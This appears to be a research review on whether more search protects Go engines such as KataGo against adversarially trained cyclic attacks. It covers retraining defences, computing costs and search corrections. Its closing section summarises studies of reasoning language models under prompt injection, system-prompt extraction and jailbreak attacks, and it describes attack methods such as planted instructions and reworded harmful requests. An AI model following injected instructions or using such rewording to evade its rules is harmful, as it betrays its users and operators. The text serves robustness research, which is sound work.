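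*Chess AI* (2021) reports that Leela Chess Zero searched 60 million positions in a composed puzzle without finding the forced mate. Leela spent 92.5% of them on a capture with a prior of 15.8%, and 7.4% on the check that starts the mate, which had a prior of 7.4%. It therefore missed the mate even after searching about 4.4 million positions that followed the right move. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, describe another position where Leela missed a winning sequence after more than a million positions, and they attribute this to the policy prior misdirecting the search. They note that a conventional alpha-beta search would typically find such a forced mate almost instantly. Both examples are single positions, and the first was composed to be difficult, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

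Newer work on simpler games also finds a gap between strong and perfect play. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained small AlphaZero-style players for Connect Four and for Chomp, a game in which players take turns removing squares from a grid. In Connect Four, the standard player agreed with an exact solver on 78.5% of moves over 60 games, but every game contained at least one mistake. When the solver's best moves were added to the training, agreement rose to 84.9%. On a 10×11 Chomp board, the same change raised agreement from 47.4% to 100% in full games, but agreement was only 82.9% in positions reached by random moves. Training on exact answers can therefore produce perfect play from the usual starting position and still leave errors elsewhere. The experiment did not vary the amount of search, so it does not show how much of the gap more search would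 have closed.

### How much of this carries over to the cyclic attack?

The Go puzzles differ from the cyclic attack most obviously in how many points are at stake. White wins the puzzles by half a point, so a one-point error in KataGo's score estimate can reverse the result. In the cyclic games, KataGo misjudges whether a group is alive and loses by 90 points or more. A network could be good at estimating close scores and bad at judging whether groups live, or the reverse. Failing to rank two endgame moves that differ by a fraction of a point is also a much more forgivable error than overlooking the death of a large group.

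The exact solver also differs from the adversary. It plays perfectly from the position on the board, but its method does not favour positions that KataGo misjudges. The adversary trained for millions of games to reach those positions. A 90.8% success rate against perfect play therefore does not measure how often KataGo would survive an opponent that looks for its errors. The puzzles do show that an evaluation can stay wrong through 200,000 visits even without an attacker.

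Life-and-death problems would make a closer test, because solving one means determining whether a group can avoid capture. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines solvers that can now solve 83 of 106 such problems on a full-sized board within five minutes each. As a solver works, it identifies the part of the board that affects the group's survival and ignores moves elsewhere. In one problem, a solver proved that two different first moves work, although the source book gives only one.

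The solver's neural network misjudged the first two moves of both solutions to that problem, and its values became accurate after the third. Search can correct this kind of error, as it did in the chess endings. Shih and colleagues did not test KataGo. Running it on the same problems with different numbers of visits would show whether it corrects its mistakes about whole groups as readily. Rings may be too large for these solvers, since the relevant area includes the ring and the stones on both sides of it. The six short traps that Wang and colleagues studied, each three moves from the capture, would be a sensible first test.

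## Does search protect an engine that has been trained against the attack?

Retraining and search together protect KataGo better than either does alone, but newly trained adversaries can still often beat it. These adversaries won between 17.5% and 78% of their games against retrained or redesigned engines at the highest search settings tested, 65,536 or 100,000 visits per move. Most of these results come from Tseng and colleagues, who examined three defences and trained new attacks against each.

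### The three defences

KataGo adopted one of the defences, training on attack positions, in December 2022. Wu started a small share of its self-play games from boards where a cyclic attack was already under way. Both sides then played on normally, so the network trained on examples of how such rings live and die. The KataGo networks released in May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024 all had this training. The December 2023 network had received about 3.3 times as much as the May 2023 one, and the May 2024 network about 4.7 times as much.

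Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of attack and defence, starting from the 2022 network that Wang and colleagues had attacked. In each round they trained the engine against the latest adversary until its results levelled off, then trained the adversary against the improved engine. The engine played 18% of its training games against the adversary, searching 300 visits per move, and the rest against itself. The final version is somewhat weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games to the original network when both search 4,096 visits, but it is far stronger than any human.

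For the remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional core of KataGo's network with a vision transformer. Each convolutional layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, whereas a vision transformer divides the board into small patches and lets distant patches exchange information directly. If local processing caused the vulnerability, the new design might remove it. They trained this engine from scratch through self-play, without any attack positions. It needs about 32,768 visits per move to play at the level of the best humans.

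### Old attacks fail and new ones succeed

The table gives the adversaries' win rates and the engine's visits per move. The adversaries always used 600 visits. The figures for the May 2023 network come from Wang and colleagues.

| Defended engine | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original cyclic: 5.9% with no search, 0% at 1,600 | Retrained cyclic: 47% at 4,096, 17.5% at 100,000 |
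| KataGo, December 2023 | Original cyclic: 0%, visits not stated | "Continuous": 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536. "Big": 35% at 65,536. "Gift": 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | "Continuous": 3% at 4,096. "Gift": 0% at 512 | "Big": 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Eighth-round adversary: about 26% at 8, about 3% at 300 | Ninth-round adversary: 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536. "Atari": 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096. "Stall": 91% at 512, 5% at 4,096 |
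| Vision transformer | Original cyclic: 2.5% at 512 | Retrained cyclic: 78% at 65,536 |

All of these attacks except the gift attack are cyclic. The "continuous" adversary is so named because its trainers kept switching it to the newest KataGo network, and the "big" adversary builds an unusually large ring. The "atari" adversary leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture, and the "stall" adversary opens by passing several times.

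Testing only against the earlier attacks makes every defence look nearly complete, which can greatly understate the risk. The May 2023 network won all 400 of its games against the original adversary at 1,600 visits, so a defender who had tested only that attack would have put the risk at under 1%. Wang and colleagues then retrained the adversary, and it won 188 of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

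The paper's introduction gives win rates of 92% against KataGo's own defence and 90% against the nine-round engine, but doesn't give the visit counts. At 4,096 visits or more, the highest reported win rate against either defence is 75%.

### What a fixed attack measures

A fixed adversary keeps setting the same trap even after the engine has learned to avoid it. Its win rate shows whether the engine has learned to avoid that trap, but gives little information about how many other traps would work.

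There are probably a great many kinds of cyclic position. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu lists some of the ways they differ: the size of the ring, whether it contains an eye and how large the eye is, whether the group inside the ring is alive or dead, how many liberties each group has, and whether a ko is involved. Once an adversary finds one kind that works, its training does little to push it toward others. Wu thinks KataGo learns ordinary races between groups well because self-play produces so many of them, but that too little of this knowledge carries over to rings.

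The events of 2024 fit this account. In February, Wu added positions from the continuous and gift adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older cyclic adversary for another 293 days of V100 computation. This was less than 1% of the computation used to train the May 2024 network, or about 9% if the older adversary's own training is included. The resulting big adversary won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits.

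Retraining an adversary can also make it worse against its old victim. After Wang and colleagues adapted the original adversary to the May 2023 network, its win rate against the undefended 2022 network fell from 97.3% to 55.8%. But two networks with different defensive training can still share a weakness. The ninth-round adversary had never trained against the December 2023 network, yet it won 66% of games against that network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096.

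These variants are nearly the same to a human. A player can usually defend by capturing the small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur would get this right almost every time.

### Do training and search add up?

Search should help a retrained engine more than one that hasn't been retrained. If retraining corrects some of the network's evaluations of rings, particularly in positions close to the capture, search can find those correct values and pass them back up the tree.

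The nine-round engine still lost about 26% of its games against the eighth-round adversary at 8 visits, so its network had not fully learned the defence, but it lost only about 3% at 300 visits. At 4 visits, every defended engine remained vulnerable. The eighth-round adversary was weak, though, having trained only against engines that searched at most 16 visits.

The pattern is less clear against new adversaries. The next table shows how much the adversary's odds of winning fall with each tenfold increase in the engine's visits. These figures come from the win rates above, using the same method as for the undefended network.

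| Engine | Adversary | Visits compared | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 and 10 million | 2.2 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 and 100,000 | 2.8 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 and 65,536 | 3.8 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big | 4,096 and 65,536 | 2.0 |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round | 4,096 and 65,536 | 1.8 |
| Nine rounds | Atari | 512 and 4,096 | 170 |
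| Nine rounds | Stall | 512 and 4,096 | 340 |

Excluding the atari and stall adversaries, two of the defended engines gain more from search than the undefended network and two gain slightly less. The differences are too small to support much of a conclusion. Each factor depends on two win rates, and the 17.5% for the May 2023 network comes from only 40 games. The 95% interval for that win rate is 7% to 33%, which would put the network's factor between about 1.5 and 5.7.

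The last three rows all concern the nine-round engine, and the benefit of search depends heavily on the attack. Eight times as much search nearly solves the problem against the atari and stall adversaries, but the ninth-round adversary still wins 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. Testing against only the first two would therefore overstate the protection. An attacker will choose the attack that search weakens least, so 1.8 is the figure that matters to a defender.

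Tseng and colleagues define robustness by how quickly an engine's win rate rises with its search, taking the slowest rise over all the adversaries considered. For comparison, they played each engine against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. Every defended engine needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat its own copy. The calculated factors are consistent with this result, since a tenfold increase in search improves KataGo's odds against an ordinary opponent by a factor of about 17.

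Retraining lowers the adversary's win rate at a given amount of search, and more search lowers it further. At 4,096 visits, the nine-round engine lost 59% of its games to the ninth-round adversary, while the undefended network lost 72% to the original adversary at ten million visits. The nine-round engine did better with about 1/2,400 as much search, although its adversary had received more than three times as much training. But the data don't show that retraining reliably makes each further increase in search more valuable.

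The transformer engine has no comparable pair of win rates, but in one test more search corrected its evaluation. Tseng and colleagues built a cyclic position on an 11×11 board that Black should win. The engine gave White a 79.9% chance on average at 512 visits and 6.5% at 2,048. When they changed one stone to break the ring, it gave White 1.7% at 512 visits. Quadrupling the visits was enough in this small, hand-made position, but in full games the same engine lost 78% of the time at 65,536 visits to an adversary trained to beat it.

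### Which attacks survive deeper search?

Training games against a searching engine are slow, so Tseng and colleagues began with a few visits and doubled the number as the adversary improved, usually stopping at 512 or 1,024. The continuous, big and ninth-round adversaries still won many games against 65,536 visits. The gift, atari and stall adversaries, trained against up to 512 visits, did not remain effective against deeper search.

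It is fairly clear why the gift attack works. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but the superko rule, which forbids recreating an earlier board position, makes that move illegal. A group that had been dead then comes back to life. Wu found that the network's predictions in such positions stayed the same whichever superko rule was in force. According to Wu, the same shape is harmless in most real games, so the network may have overgeneralized from it.

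The blind spot is only two or three moves deep, and the adversary can't easily extend it. The adversary also needs KataGo to search the area enough to play the losing move, but not enough to see what follows. KataGo plays elsewhere if there are valuable moves there, and otherwise keeps searching the same area and finds the problem. The adversary struck this balance well enough to win 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate dropped sharply beyond 1,024. A cyclic attack doesn't need this balance, because the adversary gains when KataGo searches the area less.

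Depth alone doesn't explain the atari and stall results, since both attacks use rings. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the adversaries that still worked at high visits may have had more training or a better starting point. The gift and atari adversaries started from an early version of the original adversary that could beat KataGo only when KataGo played without search, and they may have settled on fragile strategies. But the stall and big adversaries both started from later versions and trained in similar ways, and only the big one still worked at high visits. The researchers could not predict which training runs would succeed.

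The weaker adversaries searched 600 visits against the engine's 512, but this advantage does not fully explain their wins. With no search at all, the gift, atari and stall adversaries still won between 13% and 29% of their games, and with 64 visits they won between 55% and 91%.

Defensive training made attacks that work against deep search harder to find. The atari adversary passed a 60% win rate at 256 visits after about 500 V100-days of computation, less than the original adversary needed against the undefended network. Reaching the same level at 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times as much computation. Its progress then stalled, with a win rate of 4% at 4,096 visits. The nine-round engine may resist this line of attack, but the original adversary also stalled before it succeeded at high visits.

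Several of the other win rates might have risen with more training. The big adversary was still improving when Tseng and colleagues stopped training it, because games against deeper search had come to require too much computation. Wang and colleagues stopped retraining their adversary because of a conference deadline. Judging roughly from its progress, they thought its win rate might pass 90% against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits after about 10,000 days of computation, compared with the 1,155 days they had used for retraining.

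### Can people do it at high visits?

The KataGo network that Pelrine beat at 100,000 visits was one Wu had trained for a tournament. According to *Human games*, it should have been at least as strong as the 2022 network in the main experiments.

In that game, Pelrine had placed the inner group by move 36. By move 95, KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in the ring, and doing so completed the trap. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save the stones. In the game against Leela Zero, also at 100,000 visits, the engine could still have saved its ring at move 156 by capturing one of the groups around it, but it missed the chance and resigned at move 199.

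Pelrine later tried the newer attacks on the defended engines, with mixed results:

| Engine | Attack copied | Visits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1 | Won |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 256 and 512 | Several attempts, all lost |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous | 512 | Won once, after more than 20 attempts |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Big | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |
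| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | Won, the easiest of the four attacks |

In the successful game with the continuous attack, Pelrine's final threat against the ring also served a purpose elsewhere on the board. Tseng and colleagues think this may have kept the search from following up the danger to the ring. KataGo made the same critical mistake when they gave it 4,096 visits in that position.

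These games show that a person can carry out the attack against deep search, but they don't give a reliable win rate, because Pelrine knew these weaknesses well and could keep trying until an attack worked. The number of attempts suggests that defensive training made some variants much harder for a human to use. The big attack remained practical because making the ring larger is a simple goal for a human player.

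### KataGo's training since the attack

Wu built the first set of training positions largely by hand. In a December 2022 message that Wang and colleagues quote, Wu describes spending hours on contrasting examples, in which the same group appears with different numbers of liberties or eyes. About 0.08% of self-play games began from these positions, and Wu was unsure whether such a small share would have any effect.

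About two months later, in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, put the share at a few tenths of a percent. He was more than 70% confident that the weakness came mainly from the use of convolutional networks and a shortage of examples. Rings rarely matter in ordinary play, so a simple method of counting liberties would be right more than 99.9% of the time, and training would do little to teach the network a better one. The transformer's defeat is evidence against convolutional networks being a main cause, and Wu's later explanation emphasizes the shortage of examples.

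The training worked well against the attacks Wu had included. Over about six months, the original adversary's win rate fell against networks of several sizes, at a similar rate relative to the amount of data each had been trained on. The networks responded faster to the continuous adversary in 2024.

The release notes for 2025 and the first five months of 2026, collected in KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list no new work on cyclic groups. They do include one search change relevant to blind spots, an experimental cache from October 2025 that is off by default. If a user steps forward through a variation and KataGo finds a good move it had overlooked, the cache makes the search far more likely to find that move after the user steps back. This helps someone reviewing a game who already suspects a problem. It would probably do little during a game, because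 nobody would be there to lead the search to the capture.

KataGo has since moved to transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis site AI Sensei, reports that they give much stronger analysis from the same number of visits and misread complicated fights less often, but it includes no test against the cyclic attack. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues beat was small and had little training by KataGo's standards, and they did not rule out that a much deeper one would judge rings correctly.

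## Would the same computing power protect better if spent differently?

The same computing power would probably protect better if it went into training on the positions that attacks produce. Nine rounds of attack and defence added about 30% to the computing power used to train KataGo. The resulting engine did better against its strongest adversary at 4,096 visits than the undefended engine had done at ten million. Changes to the search would take less computing power to try, but no one seems to have measured how much any of them helps against a cyclic attack.

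### What ten million visits cost

Husna and Müller report how long their endgame tests took. With the strong network and 102,400 visits per position, KataGo needed nearly five hours to analyse 126 positions on one graphics processor. That works out at

$$\frac{126 \times 102{,}400}{5 \times 3{,}600\ \text{seconds}} \approx 717 \text{ visits per second}$$

At this rate, ten million visits take about 3.9 hours per move. A game in which KataGo makes 150 moves would last 24 days.

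Faster hardware shortens the wait in proportion. The earlier figure of over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware implies at most about 2,800 visits per second. Wang and colleagues also cite 16,000 per second for DeepMind's AlphaZero. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough.

| Visits per move | At 717 per second | At 2,800 per second | At 16,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 6 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
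| 65,536 | 91 seconds | 23 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 1 million | 23 minutes | 6 minutes | 1 minute |
| 10 million | 3.9 hours | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| 1 billion | 16 days | 4 days | 17 hours |

Ten million visits are impractical for someone reviewing a game at home, but well-equipped teams can manage them. Wang and colleagues say a billion visits is about a hundred times what engines use in typical computer tournaments, which implies that those engines use about ten million. But on the trend measured for the undefended network, a computer ten times as fast would only cut the adversary's win rate from 72% to about 54%.

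The attacker uses far less computation than KataGo. One evaluation by the undefended network takes about 33 billion arithmetic operations, so ten million visits take up to $3.3 \times 10^{17}$. The adversary's 600 visits take about $10^{13}$, since roughly half of them run KataGo's network and the rest run the adversary's much smaller one. In the match where KataGo lost 72% of its games, it did up to about 33,000 times as much arithmetic per move as the adversary. Reusing stored evaluations typically saves KataGo 20% to 50% of the work, which would lower that ratio to between about 17,000 and 26,000.

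### Trading search for training

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how training and search substitute for each other in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved them at many stages of training, and had the saved versions play each other. On the 9×9 board, Jones also varied the amount of search from 1 to 512 positions per move.

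For the same playing strength, ten times as much training replaced about fifteen times as much search, until only one position per move was left to search. If $T$ is the computation spent on training and $S$ the search per move, engines of equal strength lie roughly along the curve

$$S \times T^{1.18} = \text{constant}$$

because $10^{1.18}$ is about 15. Jones had expected search to be much the cheaper of the two. The explanation Jones offers for the surprise is that search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve it across all the positions that an engine might meet.

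Husna and Müller's timings suggest that a better-trained network also makes good use of computing power in Go. On the 22 original endgame puzzles, the strong network solved 73.6% with 100 visits, taking about half a second per position. The weak network solved only about 60% with 102,400 visits. That would take about ten seconds per position at the speed it reached in short searches, but the true figure may be nearer three seconds, because long searches ran 3.6 times faster than short ones for the strong network. These timings exclude training, which took much more computing power for the strong network but only has to be done once.

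The Hex rate may not apply to exploits. Jones measured strength in Elo points and set zero at the level of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Like the exact endgame solver, MoHex doesn't look for positions that its opponent misjudges. As Jones points out, Elo also assumes transitivity, an assumption the cyclic adversary violates.

Ordinary training may also reach rare positions last. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied AlphaZero-style players of four simpler board games. A few positions came up very often in their games and most came up rarely. The frequency of the $n$th most common position was roughly proportional to $1/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.8 and 1. In Connect Four, the networks' value estimates became less accurate as positions became rarer. This held even when they compared the estimates with an exact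 solver, although the rarer positions were easier to solve.

Larger networks had smaller errors overall, so more training and capacity do improve play in rare positions somewhat. But rings that decide a game are very rare in KataGo's self-play, so a tenfold increase in ordinary training would mostly go to other positions. Wang and colleagues report a small direct test in Go, using a 60-block network that the KataGo project produced before its training included cyclic positions. This network was larger than the one in the main experiments and had slightly more training, but it lost all 50 games to the cyclic adversary at 200 visits per move.

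Training aimed at the weakness replaces far more search than Jones's rate would suggest. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the undefended network took 21,681 days of V100 computation to train, and that the nine rounds raised the total to 28,296. At Jones's rate, 30% more training would replace only a 1.4-fold increase in search. In the nine-round engine, it replaced more than a 2,400-fold increase, judged by each engine's losses to the adversary trained against it. The two adversaries were different, so 2,400 is only a rough figure, and the engine also became somewhat weaker in ordinary play, but those differences don't easily explain such a large gap.

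The extra 6,615 days of training come to about 160,000 hours. If a consumer graphics card is roughly equal to a V100 and takes an hour to search a move with ten million visits, the training used as much computation as searching 160,000 moves this way, or about a thousand games. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the engine to resist them, so a more efficient way of finding attacks would save a defender far more computation than a more efficient way of retraining.

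An engine could also train while it is in use. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the engine as attackers learn to exploit it. All the adversaries described so far trained against networks that changed only when the researchers updated them, so they provide no evidence on how well this would work.

### Correcting the network's errors during the search

KataGo's search already uses a method called subtree value bias correction to learn from the network's mistakes. After exploring the moves that follow a position, the search compares the network's original estimate for that position with the average value of the positions explored after it. The difference measures the network's error. KataGo pools these errors across positions with the same pattern of stones around the last move, then adjusts the estimates of all the positions in the pool.

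If $x_i$ is the network's estimate for position $i$, $\bar{x}_i$ is the average value below it and $n_i$ is the number of visits below it, the corrected estimate is

$$x_i' = x_i - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}}$$

where the sums run over the positions in the pool. The settings that Tseng and colleagues list for the engines under attack have $\lambda = 0.45$ and $\alpha = 0.85$. KataGo thus removes a little under half of the average error it has found, and positions with more visits count for more in that average.

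Suppose the adversary has just filled one of the ring's last liberties. The network values the position at 0.98 for KataGo, but the search has found the capture and the positions searched below it average −0.50, so the error is 1.48. If this is the only position in the pool with any search below it, the correction is 0.67, and another position with the same local pattern and the same estimate drops from 0.98 to 0.31 before the search has looked beyond it. Finding the capture once can therefore lower the search's estimate of the same move in other lines.

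The method does nothing useful until the search finds a capture. If the network rates the position and every position below it in the search tree at 0.98, the measured error is zero and so is the correction. The earlier mistake may also come several moves before the capture and on the other side of the ring, where the pattern around the last move is different.

A local pattern can mislead as well, because it doesn't show how many liberties the ring has elsewhere. The same filling move might be fatal to a ring with one liberty left and harmless to a ring with six. Similarly, a pass leaves no local pattern to tell one position from another, so in October 2025 KataGo stopped applying the correction to positions after a pass.

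According to KataGo's notes for version 1.8.0, the correction adds 20 to 50 Elo points in ordinary play with searches of several thousand visits. At about 490 points per tenfold increase in search, that equals the gain from 10% to 26% more visits. The newer attacks still worked in Tseng and colleagues' tests, which had the correction on, so the correction alone does not stop them. Tseng and colleagues did not run the same games with it off, so it could have provided anything from none to a substantial part of the protection that search gave.

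### Trusting some estimates more than others

KataGo also gives some of the network's estimates more weight than others. The network predicts how far its value estimate is likely to differ from the search's own estimates a few moves later in the game. When the search averages the positions below a move, it gives less weight to those with a large predicted error:

$$V = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

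Here $x_i$ is the estimate for a position and $w_i$ is its weight. The weighting should make the average more reliable when the network can identify the positions it evaluates less accurately. In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, KataGo's developer, lightvector, attributed a gain of about 75 Elo points with the same network to all of that version's search improvements combined.

Spending the computing power differently could either help or hinder a cyclic attack. In an example with invented values, 900 of 1,000 positions contain a ring of stones that will be captured, but the network rates them at 0.98. The other 100 show that KataGo has lost and have a value of −1.

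| Weights | Average value of the move |
|---|---|
| All positions equal | 0.78 |
| Misjudged ring positions count a quarter as much | 0.37 |
| Correctly judged positions count a quarter as much | 0.93 |

The approach in the middle row depends on the network predicting a high error in positions with rings. I doubt it usually does, but its 99% win estimates don't settle the question, because the network outputs its win estimate and its predicted error separately.

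The network learned to predict its errors from self-play, where a side with a 99% chance of winning nearly always wins. In a cyclic attack, the search's estimates also tend to stay wrong until the ring is about to die, so even a good prediction of the next few estimates would give little warning. The result in the last row could occur if the network becomes less certain when the fight around the ring is about to be decided, which is also when its values start to be right.

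KataGo users could check whether the network's uncertainty rises when a ring is present. According to KataGo's *Releases*, the analysis engine reports two measures of this uncertainty for each position. Users could compare them on pairs of boards that differ by one stone, with the ring intact on one and broken on the other. Tseng and colleagues also had this weighting on, again without a comparison game in which it was off.

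### Looking harder at unlikely moves

In the earlier example of two unlikely liberty-filling moves, the search needed about 900,000 visits to reach the second one. Doubling the exploration constant from 1.1 to 2.2 would cut this to about 75,000. The reduction is more than tenfold because the larger constant reduces the visits needed at both steps.

Exploring more widely means reading the main lines less deeply, and KataGo already compromises between the two. In the settings that Tseng and colleagues list, the exploration constant starts at 1.0 and grows with the logarithm of the search size, so large searches explore more widely than small ones.

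No one appears to have varied the exploration constant in games against an adversary. The experiment would take little computing power because it needs no training, and it could start with the ten positions that Wang and colleagues searched at up to 500,000 visits. If low priors are the main obstacle, a wider search should find the saving moves with fewer visits. If the network's values are the obstacle, as they seem to be in the hardest positions, a wider search will help only when it reaches the capture.

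A defender could also leave the main search's method unchanged and give a tenth of its visits to a separate search that only looks for ways to capture KataGo's largest groups. Losing those visits would lower KataGo's strength in ordinary play by about 22 Elo points. This defense is also untested.

### Solving the local fight exactly

An exact solver doesn't depend on the network's judgement, so it could in principle remove the blind spot wherever the solver can be used. But decomposition search, the method behind Husna and Müller's solver, is poorly suited to cyclic attacks because it uses stones that are certain to be safe to divide the board. In a cyclic attack, the ring and the stones around it are all in danger until the fight ends, so there may be no safe stones where the solver needs them.

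A solver that checks only whether the opponent can capture one particular group would have an easier task. If it considers ten local moves per turn and searches nine moves ahead, perfect pruning leaves about 110,000 lines to examine. Real pruning is less efficient, but each step takes little computation because the solver can apply the rules of capture without running the network. The search could then use the solver's result in place of the network's estimate, as it does with the result of a finished game.

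Such a solver could still miss captures, because threats elsewhere on the board and ko fights can postpone a capture beyond nine moves. Failing to find a capture within the nine-move limit would therefore not prove the group safe. Giving the network exact facts is not enough either. According to Wang and colleagues, hand-written code already gives KataGo's network information about liberty counts, and the network still misjudges rings. There are no published games between an engine with a local capture solver and a cyclic adversary.

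Wang and colleagues did test an exact rule, a ban on early passing, and it shows how such a rule can backfire. An algorithm identifies groups that the opponent could never capture, even if their owner always passed. KataGo may pass only when it has no legal move left, good or bad, outside the territory enclosed by its own groups of this kind. The ban stopped the pass attack and required almost no extra computation.

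It also made KataGo play badly in a seki, a standoff in which whichever side moves first loses its stones. Both sides should leave the area alone, which near the end of the game can mean passing. In one position, the original engine passed with 128 visits and won by 8.5 points, while the engine with the ban had to play into the standoff and lost by 25.5. An adversary that started from an early KataGo network learned to set up these positions consistently, although it lost to the engine without the ban.

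A simple rule, such as capturing loose stones when far ahead, might protect a large lead with less computation than a solver. During the cyclic adversary's training, its win rate against a weak early KataGo network fell while its results against stronger networks improved. Wang and colleagues think the weak network survived by accident. When far ahead, it often captured loose stones it could have ignored, and some of those captures saved its large group.

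When a strong engine such as KataGo has a large estimated lead, it could deliberately give up a few points to capture the small group inside a ring, as a human player would. This rule would need almost no computation, but no one has reported testing it on a strong network. An adversary trained against it might learn to keep the inner group safe from capture, or to keep the score close enough that KataGo never applies the rule.

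## Does extra thinking time protect language models in the same way?

Extra thinking time helps language models most against attacks that tell them to break a clear instruction. It helps much less when the rule is vague or the model's mistake comes from its training, and in some tests it makes attacks more likely to succeed. KataGo plays by clear rules and still has a learned blind spot, so evidence from language models doesn't directly apply to it.

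A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning first and then gives an answer based on it. Giving such a model more inference-time compute usually means letting it write more reasoning tokens.

### Reasoning against a clear instruction

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. They varied how much reasoning they requested from the models and did not train them against the attacks. In the simplest tasks, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text where the attacker could write almost anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven.

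The researchers also varied the attacker's effort. One attack filled the block with more and more examples of the wrong behaviour. In another, a second language model made up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. A third used full access to the model's parameters, which ordinary users don't have, to optimise the input numerically. In a web-browsing test, the attacker planted more and more instructions on a page that the model had to read.

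For a given amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. This happened on the mathematics tasks when the attacker supplied examples of the wrong behaviour, and in most settings of the browsing test. The numerical attack was harder to stop, and with enough unrestricted input it succeeded almost every time. More reasoning still helped in nearly all the tasks, but it helped least when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

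In some cases, attacks succeeded more often as reasoning increased, then less often. With very little reasoning, the model rarely gave the correct answer multiplied by seven, probably because it couldn't follow the attacker's pattern. With a moderate amount, it could do what the attacker wanted, and with more, it could recognise that it should ignore the request. Someone who tested only low levels of reasoning could therefore conclude that reasoning makes the model less safe.

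Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five reasoning levels without knowing which level they faced. The testers found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each level's prompts at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
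| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

An attempt's chance of success fell from about 9% at the lowest level to about 4% at the highest. With 20 successes per level, and assuming independent attempts, the true ratio of the first rate to the second could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 3.8. People who could adapt still broke the model at every level, so extra thinking time protected it much less than on the mathematics tasks.

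### When the rule is vague

Extra reasoning gave little protection when an attacking language model could reword requests for harmful information. The attacker needed only a few attempts to succeed at any reasoning level. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the answers were graded. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request, so answering it might no longer break OpenAI's policy, but the grader still compared the answer with the original request.

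More reasoning did help against a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. The researchers combined these with 60 forbidden requests and scored the model on the worst tenth of its responses to each request. Its score rose almost steadily as it reasoned more. Reasoning can therefore help even when the rules are vague, but the vagueness lets an adaptive attacker look for a version of the request that the rules don't clearly forbid.

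Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge who applies a law that someone else wrote. More time helps the judge apply the law but doesn't fix its loopholes. The rules of Go are complete, since they settle every finished game. KataGo still misapplies them to rings of stones, so clear rules alone can't prevent exploits.

An attacker can also target the reasoning process. One prompt made o1-mini reason less and left it more vulnerable, but it worked less well on o1-preview. At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in cases with a typical amount. The model sometimes seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops, so longer reasoning didn't always mean a more careful decision.

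### Open models and visible reasoning

Tong Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 smaller models whose parameters anyone can download. They set budgets from 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. If a model reached its budget, they made it answer immediately. If it stopped reasoning earlier, they added "Wait" to make it continue.

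The tests covered three kinds of attack. In prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material the model is processing, such as a document. In prompt extraction, the attacker tries to get the model to reveal a secret from its instructions. The third kind was a direct request for harmful content. The table gives approximate results for individual models, judged only by their final answers.

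| Attack | Model | Resisted with 100 tokens | Resisted with 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
| Prompt extraction | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |

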